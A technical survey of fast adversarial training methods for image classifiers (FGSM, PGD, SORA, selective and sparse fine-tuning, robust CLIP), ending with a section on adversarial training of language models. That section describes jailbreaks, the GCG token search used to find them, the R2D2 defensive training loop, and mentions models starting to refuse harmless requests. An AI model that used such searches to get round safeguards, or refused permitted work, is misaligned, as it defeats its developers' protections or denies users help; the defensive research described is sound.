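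The 45% target also favored the one-step method. In a longer run with the same tricks, PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Wong and colleagues called one-step training "as effective as" PGD, but their table doesn't support that.

When one-step training works, though, the robustness is real. For two small MNIST networks, an exact solver measured the share of test pictures on which no change of up to 0.1 of the brightness range could cause an error. The share was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. No attack within that limit can lower these figures, because the solver covers every allowed change.

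### How one-step training collapses

The two zeros in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting, a name that Wong and colleagues gave to a sudden collapse during single-step training. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, followed how the loss around a training picture changes as this happens:

1. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line as the picture moves in the attack's direction. One large step and several small ones do similar damage, so the network scores about the same against FGSM and PGD.
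2. The boundary between classes then begins to bend around the original picture and its attacked version. The loss between the two starts to bulge, but the network still classifies everything there correctly.
3. The bulge grows until the network misclassifies pictures part of the way along. The one-step attack jumps over them and lands on a picture that the network gets right, whereas PGD's smaller steps land in the bulge.
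4. The network keeps training on pictures that no longer fool it, and some have a lower loss than the originals. This distorts the loss further. Accuracy against FGSM climbs while accuracy against PGD falls to almost nothing.

The collapse usually takes less than one epoch, and one-step training rarely recovers from it. Clean accuracy often stays high, so a developer who watches only clean and FGSM accuracy may think training is going well. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collapsed network from Teymourian and colleagues correctly classified 36.6% of clean pictures, 88.2% of FGSM pictures and 0.01% of PGD pictures.

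A collapsed network can even resist a large FGSM step better than a small one. One such CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 38.2% against FGSM with a step of 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Its accuracy against PGD was below 0.2% at all three budgets. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network has learned to resist particular step sizes instead of the whole range.

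The min-max objective explains why this can happen. Training lowers the loss at whichever picture the attack returns. If the attack always returned the worst picture in the range, training could lower that loss only by making the network right everywhere in the range. With a one-step attack, training can also reshape the loss so that the step ends at a picture where the loss is low.

Variety in the training pictures makes the second way harder. FGSM from an unaltered picture moves every colour value by exactly 8/255 (or leaves it alone, if the gradient is zero), so the network never trains on the values in between. A step of 16/255 from a random start has the same problem, because the start is at most 8/255 from the original value. The step always reaches or passes the edge of the range, and clipping leaves every value exactly 8/255 from the original. A step of 10/255 from a random start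 leaves many values short of the edge.

Wong and colleagues partly rescued failed runs by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping training when it dropped. For FGSM without a random start, this gave 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended so early.

### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads an attack to them. Once it occurs, the gradient at the original picture poorly predicts the loss a full step away. PGD still finds the adversarial examples easily because it recomputes the gradient after every small step.

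Gradient masking can also make PGD tests overestimate a network's robustness. On PathMNIST, a medical dataset, Teymourian and colleagues found that networks trained with a one-step method called N-FGSM had 18.8% accuracy against ten-step PGD but only 1.9% against AutoAttack.

Pan and Yao report an even larger gap for ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss. Its three CIFAR-10 runs averaged 47.2% accuracy against 50-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. These figures fit two successful runs and one failed run that scored about 37% against PGD but only about 3% under AutoAttack, a failure that even 50 steps of PGD would not have exposed.

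One check for gradient masking is to attack a network with adversarial examples made for a different network. An attacker who can see the defended network's gradients should do better than one who can't, so if the transferred examples work better, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack includes a similar check, since its Square Attack doesn't use gradients.

### More noise or a straighter loss

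A random start reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. Teymourian and colleagues used one on CIFAR-10 and got 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a small network, PreActResNet-18, but 0.00% with the larger WideResNet-28-10.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds more noise. Its random start can change each colour value by up to twice the budget. It then takes a step of the full budget and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. A colour value can therefore end up 24/255 from its original, three times the budget, and the training pictures vary much more. N-FGSM needs the same computation as the random-start method. In the same tests, it scored 44.0% with the small network and 45.3% with the large one, so it prevented the collapse there. Clean accuracy on the small network was 79.1%, 3.6 points lower than with the ordinary random start.

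GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion in 2020, tries to keep the loss straight. If the gradient points the same way everywhere within the budget, then one large step is as good as many small ones. GradAlign adds a penalty to the loss when this isn't so:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is the one-step attack, η is random noise within the budget, and λ, usually 0.2, sets the weight of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when the gradients at the original and noisy pictures point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles.

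GradAlign's penalty is slow to compute because it is made of gradients, and the weight update has to differentiate through them. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds and reached 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 47.8% in 1,941 seconds. Although GradAlign is meant to be a fast method, on Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD with weight averaging (28,573 seconds), and scored two points lower.

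### SORA's adaptive step

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fast method should also work on new datasets without retuning, because a developer who has to repeat a fast run many times might as well use PGD. Their method, SORA, shortens the attack step when the loss starts to curve.

The rule assumes that the slope of the loss in the attack's direction falls linearly with distance. If the slope halves over a step of 8/255, it reaches zero at 16/255, where the loss peaks, and a longer step would overshoot. In general, if a step of size α leaves a share *r* of the original slope, the peak lies at α/(1 − *r*).

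SORA measures this share without any extra passes through the network. Let *g* be the gradient at the random start, *p* the sign of each of its components, and *g′* the gradient at the attacked picture, which the weight update provides almost for free, as in Free training. The slope in the attack's direction is $\lVert g\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in *g*, at the start of the step, and $p\cdot g'$ at the end. SORA keeps a running average *v* of their ratio and uses it to set the largest step, α\*, for the next batch:

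$$v\leftarrow 0.95\,v+0.05\,\frac{p\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

$$\alpha^{*}=\begin{cases}\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \dfrac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)&\text{if }v<1\\[2ex]\alpha_{\max}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The usual settings are $\alpha_{\max}$ = 16/255 and $\alpha_0$ = 0.02, or about 5/255. When the loss is nearly linear, *v* is close to 1 and α\* stays at its maximum. Once *v* falls below about 0.68, α\* shrinks, to roughly 10/255 at *v* = 0.5 and 5/255 at *v* = 0. Each colour value then gets its own random step between 0 and α\*.

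The geometry holds exactly only if the loss is quadratic. SORA also replaces the actual step size in the numerator with a constant and measures curvature on earlier batches. The result is more a sensible rule of thumb than the optimal step.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout and scored 43.8% under AutoAttack with the small network, level with N-FGSM's 44.0%. The difference appears on PathMNIST, which contains 28×28 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Teymourian and colleagues report these results at 8/255, with standard deviations over repeated runs:

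| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% ± 0.8 |
| Free | 70.4% | 31.6% ± 5.8 |
| ELLE | 79.8% | 34.6% ± 1.1 |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% ± 1.6 |
| Two-step PGD | 83.5% | 40.8% ± 0.2 |
| Ten-step PGD | 77.6% | 50.7% ± 0.5 |

Most of SORA's robustness here comes from the adaptive step. Removing it cut accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between colour values made almost no difference.

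The gap between 35.5% and 1.9% still somewhat overstates SORA's advantage. Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's three settings on PathMNIST, because CIFAR-10 never triggered the adjustment, but ran N-FGSM with the settings recommended in its paper. When they halved N-FGSM's step, its accuracy against ten-step PGD rose from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but fell from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. SORA does therefore have the advantage that one set of values works on both datasets. But it is also sensitive to its settings. Raising $\alpha_0$ from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its PathMNIST accuracy against PGD from 45.6% to 19.9%.

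The last two rows of the table are less favorable to SORA, because two-step PGD had five points more robust accuracy and about one point less clean accuracy. Two-step PGD takes about 50% more computation, since it needs three forward and three backward passes per batch and SORA needs two of each. It looks like the safer choice on a new dataset where it isn't known whether one-step training is stable.

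SORA's measurements may be useful even without its step rule. Teymourian and colleagues also compute PertAlign, the cosine between *g* and *g′*, which drops towards zero when a collapse begins. In one FGSM run, it started to fall around update 3,775, about 50 updates before the network's accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A training program could monitor PertAlign with almost no extra computation and switch to PGD when it drops.

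### Twenty methods in one set-up

Papers on fast training use different networks, schedules and techniques, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark (April 2026) runs over twenty methods in one codebase, on the same small networks, for 100 epochs and without extra data. The standard recipe includes weight averaging and label smoothing. The benchmark runs each method three times and keeps the version from each run with the best accuracy against ten-step PGD on held-out images. A network that collapses late in training can therefore still get a respectable score, based on a version saved before the collapse.

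These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations over the three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% ± 0.3 | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| PGD without averaging | 85.4% ± 0.1 | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| NuAT | 81.0% ± 0.9 | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.7% ± 0.5 | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
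| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% ± 0.6 | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% ± 2.1 | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% ± 2.3 | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| Free | 75.2% ± 0.4 | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% ± 4.7 | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |

LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training to prevent the collapse. The reasoning is presumably that an attack computed from the correct label can carry traces of that label, which the network could learn to use. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked pictures. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training, and FGSM-RS-CS is designed to converge more smoothly.

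Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can "match or surpass" PGD. On CIFAR-10, they surpass PGD only when it is trained without weight averaging, which is an unfair comparison because the one-step methods all used averaging. Against PGD with averaging, LIET is half a point behind, a small gap but more than three times the standard deviation of either method. LIET is also slightly behind on CIFAR-100, and its lead of 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between runs. Overall, LIET nearly matches PGD's robustness and takes 60% to 67% less training time.

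Clean accuracy complicates this. The next table gives clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second:

| Dataset | PGD with averaging | LIET | FGSM-PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4 / 50.5 | 80.7 / 50.0 | 79.7 / 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.6 / 26.9 | 50.5 / 26.6 | 56.6 / 26.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 48.1 / 19.8 | 44.8 / 19.9 | 47.9 / 19.6 |

On CIFAR-100, LIET gives up seven points of clean accuracy. FGSM-PGI gives up only one, for slightly less robustness and a similar training time, which makes it the better choice there for most purposes. Its weakness is memory. On Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET. (Pan and Yao are also two of LIET's four developers, though they have published the benchmark's code, so others can check the comparison.)

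With a plain random start, scores on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, so a developer who trains one network can't count on getting the average score. A method that does well on one dataset can also do poorly on another. NuAT was the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it averaged 14.4% under AutoAttack, about half of LIET's score, and its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

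The benchmark leaves out an obvious comparison with PGD run for fewer epochs. In the 2,605 seconds that LIET took, PGD could have run for about 37 epochs instead of 100. Wong and colleagues had found that PGD reached 45% in 10 epochs with a suitable learning rate. A shorter PGD run might therefore save some of the time that one-step methods save, with less risk of collapse.

### Training without input gradients

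All of these methods differentiate the loss with respect to the picture at least once per update. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, August 2026) describes a method that never computes this derivative. The method applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. For any given picture, such a network acts as a linear function until a change to the picture switches some unit on or off.

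At each layer ℓ, the method takes the difference between the values after and before the ReLUs and sends it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result, $\phi_\ell$, approximates a direction in which small changes to the picture can greatly alter the network's output. Training then minimises

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{\ell}L\big(f(x)+\gamma\,\phi_\ell(x),\ \hat f(x)\big)$$

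Here *f*(*x*) is the network's raw output, $\hat f(x)$ is the answer it currently gives, and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. The second term is large if a push along $\phi_\ell$ would change the answer. The method needs only a longer forward pass and one ordinary backward pass, with no search for a worst case.

On MNIST, Johnson and Rim measured about 5.4 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, plus 2.65 seconds for each PGD step. Their method took 12.7 seconds per epoch, equivalent to training with 2.8 PGD steps, so it is faster than PGD with three or more steps and slower than PGD with one or two. It was 8.7 times faster than 40-step PGD, which is common on MNIST.

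The timings leave out some of the work, because Johnson and Rim trained from 25 random initialisations and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. The forward pass also gets longer with every layer, so the break-even point could be much higher for a deep network. They suggest a way to share computation between layers but have not yet used it.

Johnson and Rim's method matches three-step PGD for attack budgets of up to 2% of the picture's overall (Euclidean) length, but attacks that small barely affect even an undefended network. At 2%, AutoAttack left the undefended network with 98.6% accuracy and both defended ones with about 99.0%. At 7.5%, the budget used in training, their method scored 94.9%, three-step PGD 96.2% and the undefended network 88.4%. At 15%, the scores were 60.3%, 72.5% and 17.5%. Three-step PGD takes only about 5% more time per epoch, so it is the better choice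 wherever attacks substantially reduce an undefended network's accuracy.

The method seems to avoid gradient masking, since attacks made directly against the trained network were more effective than those transferred from other networks. The network kept 97.3% accuracy on adversarial examples made against a second network trained in the same way, and 98.5% on those made against the undefended network. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST, where all the networks scored above 99% on clean images, so there is no evidence yet of how the method would affect clean accuracy on a harder dataset.

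## Attacking fewer examples and updating fewer parameters

Single-step methods reduce the computation per attack but still attack every image. Selective adversarial training runs a multi-step attack on only a fraction ρ of each batch. Other methods start from a pretrained network, and some of them update only a few of its weights. Attacking fewer images saves computation, whereas updating fewer weights mainly saves memory and doesn't change the computation needed for the attack.

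### The ideal saving and the real one

If the attack were the only cost, attacking a quarter of the pictures would make training four times as fast, and in general the speed-up would be 1/ρ. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, give this figure for the attack computation their method saves. But the network still has to learn from the whole batch. Counted in forward passes per picture, full adversarial training takes 2*k* for a *k*-step attack and 3 for the weight update. Ye and colleagues train on the whole unaltered batch and also on the attacked pictures, so their speed-up should be

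$$\frac{2k+3}{2k\rho+3+3\rho+s}$$

The terms in the denominator measure compute: 2*k*ρ for the attack, 3 for ordinary training, 3ρ for training on the attacked pictures, and *s* for choosing which pictures to attack. With ten steps and ρ = 0.25, the speed-up is 23/(8.75 + *s*). Training is 2.6 times as fast if choosing the pictures takes no compute, and 2.4 times as fast if it takes one forward pass. Even if ρ fell almost to zero, the speed-up could not exceed 23/3, or about 7.7.

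The formula also shows that selecting which examples to attack saves little or no time when the attack has a single step. With *k* = 1 and ρ = 0.25, the speed-up is at most 1.2, and if selection needs an extra forward pass, training is slower than attacking every example.

On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues measured 198.5 minutes for selective training and 255.6 for full PGD training. They describe this as a nearly twofold speed-up, but it is about 1.3-fold, or 22% less time. A saving this small would make sense if the attack took only 30% of the full run, but it accounts for 87% of the operations. They don't report how long each part of training took. One possible reason for the small saving is that a GPU often needs more than a quarter of the time to process a quarter of a batch, because small batches leave part of the chip idle.

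*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also gives the time for ordinary training, which makes it easier to see where the speed-up is lost. Its method attacks 20% of the images, so the ideal speed-up is fivefold. The "expected" column below is the time for ordinary training plus a fifth of the extra time that full PGD takes. All times are in minutes.

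| Dataset | Ordinary training | Full PGD | Expected at 20% | Measured at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8.1 | 36.6 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.7 | 230.2 | 97.8 | 114.0 |

The measured speed-ups are 2.3 and 2.0. They fall short of five mostly because ordinary training is still required. The difference between the last two columns, about 14% of each selective run, is presumably time spent on selection. The savings are useful, and the paper reports higher robust accuracy than full PGD training on both datasets.

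### Rules for choosing the pictures

Ye and colleagues' main rule favours pictures near the boundary between classes. A picture's margin is the network's raw output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. The program draws pictures at random with probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|\text{margin}|+\epsilon}$$

where ϵ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A picture with a margin of 0.1 is therefore about 20 times as likely to enter the attacked subset as one with a margin of 2. Because the rule ignores the margin's sign, it passes over hopelessly misclassified pictures as well as easy ones. For the first two epochs, when margins mean little, the program picks pictures uniformly at random.

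Their alternative rule, gradient matching, computes how each picture alone would change the weights and favours pictures whose change points in the same direction as the batch average. This requires a separate weight gradient for every picture, which takes more computation than calculating a margin.

The results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and with a quarter of each batch attacked, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against 40-step PGD |
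|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| Full PGD | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| Selected by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| Selected by gradient matching | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| Random subset | 71.3% | 30.2% |

The margin rule appears to beat full PGD training, but the baselines look weak. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network usually scores about 95% on clean images and close to 0% under attack at this budget. Full PGD training brings similar networks to well over 40%, even under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues say they also tested with AutoAttack but report no scores from it.

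Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, look for vulnerable images without computing any gradients. Every four epochs, they alter each training image three times, each time shifting every colour value at random by up to 60 of the 255 levels and drawing a few thin lines at random positions. If the predicted class changes, the image joins the vulnerable subset, which holds about 30–40% of the training set. They attack images from this subset in every third training iteration and use ordinary training on the full set in the other two.

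Added to FGSM training, this cut the time from 37.9 to 10.8 minutes on MNIST and from 49.7 to 25.1 hours on CIFAR-10, speed-ups of 3.5 and 2.0 times. Added to Free training on ImageNet, it cut the time from 64.1 to 53.5 hours, a speed-up of only 1.2 times, because Free training's attack adds almost no time and skipping it saves little.

Robust accuracy rose by 1.0 point on MNIST, and fell by 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet (where the right label only had to be among the network's top five). I would put little weight on these accuracies. The CIFAR-10 networks scored about 86% at a budget of 4/255, far above the 58% that Tsipras and colleagues got from PGD training, so the test attack was probably FGSM, which a network can resist even after catastrophic overfitting. Gupta and Narayan report clean accuracy only for ordinary networks, so their method's effect on it is unknown.

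### Random subsets do surprisingly well

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, asked how much robustness spreads to pictures that the training never attacks. They fixed the attacked subset before training began, so the network never saw an attacked version of any other picture. When they attacked only the cats in CIFAR-10, the network reached 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes. When they attacked only the cars, it reached 17.1%, compared with about 0% for ordinary training. (Their budget limited the total change to 0.5.)

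Mixing the classes worked better. Attacking half of the pictures gave nearly the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack as full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. Based on the operation count, attacking half of the pictures with the seven-step attack should make training about 1.7 times as fast. Networks trained with less than half of the pictures attacked also had higher clean accuracy than those trained with all of them attacked, so adjusting ρ is another way to trade robustness for accuracy.

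Losch and colleagues then compared three ways to choose the subset: the pictures an ordinary network had been most uncertain about during training, those it had been least uncertain about, and a random selection. Attacking the most uncertain pictures gave much more robustness than attacking the least uncertain, but a random subset did about as well as the most uncertain one at every subset size. Random selection also avoids having to train an ordinary network first to rank the pictures.

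This conflicts with Ye and colleagues' results, in which the random subset scored eight points below full PGD training. Losch and colleagues' evidence is better because they used AutoAttack, three datasets and repeated random draws. Ye and colleagues' random-subset network also had clean accuracy seven points lower than the network with full PGD training. That is odd for a network that saw fewer attacks, and it suggests a problem with that run.

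There is another reason to doubt that the hardest pictures should be attacked most. Lee and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with the 5,000 hardest training pictures and one without them. Under attack, the first classified up to 100% of these pictures correctly and the second about 0%, so the first had memorised them. Giving the same pictures random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set. If their correct labels contribute so little, attacks on them are probably wasted.

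The most useful pictures may lie in between, where the network can still learn a defence that works on other pictures. The margin rule would favour them. But *Robust Alignment* found that weakening the attack on pictures very close to the boundary barely affected robustness, which is evidence against this idea. Until someone compares these rules under the same conditions, a random subset is a sensible default, and a selection rule is worth using only if it gives higher robust accuracy for the same training time.

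### Starting from a trained network

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a network that has already had ordinary training and continues training it on images altered by an attack. Each step takes as much computation as a step of adversarial training from scratch, but fewer steps are needed because the network already has useful features. Fine-tuning also saves computation by reusing one compute-heavy training run for many tasks.

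Memory can still be a problem with large networks. Training has to store each weight, its gradient, and one or two further numbers that the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into updates) keeps for each weight. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, reduce this by updating only about 5% of the weights. Their method works as follows:

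1. Run one epoch of adversarial training as a calibration.
2. Give each weight $\theta_i$ a score equal to the average size of its gradient on attacked pictures:

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\nabla_{\theta_i}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big|\Big]$$

3. Select the weights with the highest scores and freeze all the others at their original values.
4. Continue adversarial training, updating only the selected weights.

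The gradient is very unevenly distributed across the weights. In ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, the 5% with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total. Setting those weights to zero in an adversarially fine-tuned network cut its accuracy against PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%.

The choice of weights also matters for training. Updating the 5% with the highest scores gave 44.4% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10. Choosing the 5% by their gradients on clean images gave 25.4%, and choosing at random gave 11.9%. By epoch 10, only 56% of the weights chosen at the start would still have been chosen, but Wang and colleagues did not test choosing new weights during training.

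### Less memory, the same attack

The table compares this method with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. All three start from the same ViT-B, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sparse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | 85.2 million | 4.7 million | 3.1 million |
| Clean accuracy | 85.0% | 79.5% | 82.6% |
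| AutoAttack accuracy | 41.2% | 38.6% | 41.6% |
| Peak memory | 6.55 GiB | 6.13 GiB | 5.58 GiB |
| Time for 40 epochs | 4.86 hours | 7.08 hours | 4.84 hours |

Sparse fine-tuning trains 96% fewer weights than full fine-tuning but takes the same time, not counting the calibration epoch, because the attack needs the gradient with respect to the image, and computing it requires backpropagation through every layer, including the frozen ones. LoRA is 46% slower, presumably because its added matrices are used in every pass of the attack.

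Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method saves no time, and suggest that selecting whole rows of weights could speed up training. Any speed-up would be small, however. In a run with ten attack steps, the total work is equivalent to 23 forward passes, and computing the weight gradients accounts for about one of them, so skipping nearly all of that computation would save about 4%.

Peak memory fell by 15%, much less than the number of trained weights did, because most memory holds the network's intermediate results for each batch. The benefit should grow with network size. For a transformer with 632 million weights and Adam, a common optimiser, Wang and colleagues calculate that the memory for the weights, gradients and optimiser would fall from 9.4 to 4.9 GiB.

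Storage shrinks much more. A developer who keeps versions of one network for several tasks could store the original once and, for each task, only the changed weights and their positions. For ViT-B, this takes about 25 MB per task instead of 341 MB. Running the network takes as much computation as before, since it still uses all its weights.

Sparse fine-tuning also preserves accuracy best on ViT-B. On two other transformers, ViT-S and Swin-B, it lost nearly five points of clean accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, and two to three points under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B, it lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, while LoRA's robust accuracy fell to 4.9%.

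None of these scores is high. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a much smaller network trained from scratch with PGD and weight averaging reached 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. A developer who needs robustness on small images may do better without the large pretrained network.

### What fine-tuning CLIP does to other tasks

CLIP can classify pictures for tasks it never trained on. It turns the picture and one sentence per class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers called embeddings, then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Fine-tuning on one dataset can damage this ability, so a developer has to check accuracy on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

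The standard method, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to assign attacked ImageNet pictures to the right class. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses CLIP's original task of matching pictures to captions. Its method, AdvFLYP, trains the encoder on a million captioned pictures from the web to match each attacked picture to its own caption among the 256 in the batch. A fuller version adds two penalties. One keeps the embeddings of attacked pictures close to those of the clean pictures and to those that the original CLIP would give, and the other does the same for the matching probabilities.

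The next table gives averages over 14 datasets that none of the methods used for fine-tuning. PMG-AFT is TeCoA plus a penalty for outputs that differ from the original CLIP's. FARE uses no labels and trains the embedding only to change little when the input is attacked.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
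| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The most robust of these models thus loses 6.2 points of clean accuracy on other tasks, and TeCoA loses 10.7. With AdvFLYP and its penalties, the loss varied by dataset: accuracy fell by less than two points on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, but by 14 points on both food photographs and satellite images.

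The budget is also only 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255. The same model's AutoAttack accuracy was 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

This damage may not show up in accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset. Adversarial fine-tuning with PMG-AFT raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 61.7%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, the collection of natural photographs that fool classifiers, from 29.7% to 12.3%. AdvFLYP lowered ImageNet-A accuracy to 13.3%.

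An experiment by Xing and colleagues suggests that captions matter more to AdvFLYP's advantage than the explanation they give, which is that its web data resemble CLIP's original training set. They had another model write a caption for every ImageNet picture and trained on these pairs, without any web pictures. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 36.9%, about four-fifths of the way from PMG-AFT's accuracy to that of AdvFLYP with penalties.

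Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, also use richer text, but they use it in the attack. They found that an attack aimed at "A photo of a dog" often fails when a fuller description replaces that sentence. Their attack therefore reduces the picture's average similarity to five descriptions of its class, written by a language model and filtered for relevance. After fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, the model averaged 35.4% accuracy against 100-step PGD on 15 other datasets, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR, the method they built on. Clean accuracy was 55.3%.

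The "CLIP" baseline in their table, with 52.7% clean accuracy, is a CLIP that they had fine-tuned on clean Tiny-ImageNet pictures. Their method is more accurate than this baseline but probably less accurate than the original CLIP. Thirteen of their datasets also appear in Xing and colleagues' study, which tested the original model. On those, the original CLIP averages 65.6%, the clean fine-tuned one 53.7% and the semantic-aware one 56.4%. The two groups may have used different prompts or test pictures, but such differences are unlikely to explain the nine-point gap between the original and semantic-aware models.

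The comparison also suggests that much of the loss comes from narrow fine-tuning data rather than the attacks, since fine-tuning without attacks caused an even larger loss. Consistent with this, Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP without attacks on 100,000 captioned web pictures left its average accuracy unchanged at about 62%, while using the same number of ImageNet pictures lowered it to 60.5%.

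The two groups report very different robustness for TGA-ZSR. At the same budget of 1/255, Xing and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 37.9% under PGD to 0.07% under AutoAttack, a drop typical of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% under AutoAttack, and 30.1% for their own method. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet and Xing and colleagues on ImageNet, which may explain the difference. Because the semantic-aware method uses TGA-ZSR's loss function, its robustness is uncertain until someone independently repeats the AutoAttack test.

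## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep the right label, but chatbots write free text, so it teaches them to keep refusing harmful requests. It searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse, and trains the model to refuse them. Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. The training takes a lot of compute because searching text is slow, and its main side effect is that the model starts refusing harmless requests.

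### Why searching text is slow

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, and computes with those. An attacker who may add 20 tokens to a request, from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about $10^{90}$ possible additions. That is far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ variants of a CIFAR-10 image, so the number of possibilities doesn't explain why text is harder.

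The gradient is less useful for text than for images. PGD can change colour values slightly, but replacing a token is a jump, and the gradient predicts the effect of a jump poorly. The standard automated search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on hundreds of candidates, keeps the best one and repeats.

According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), a single GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the attack took 20 minutes per prompt on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for a model with 7 billion weights.

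### R2D2 reuses its attack prompts

Mazeika and colleagues made this search affordable by borrowing an idea from Free training, which carries each perturbation over to the next step. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. Pick eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. Update the model so that these prompts make the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely.
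3. Train on ordinary conversations in the same update, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Every 50 steps, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The loss has one term for each aim:

$$-\log\big(1-p_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\log p_{\text{refusal}}-\log p_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first two terms use the model's probabilities for the harmful answer and for a fixed refusal after an attack prompt. The third uses its probability for a good reply in an ordinary conversation.

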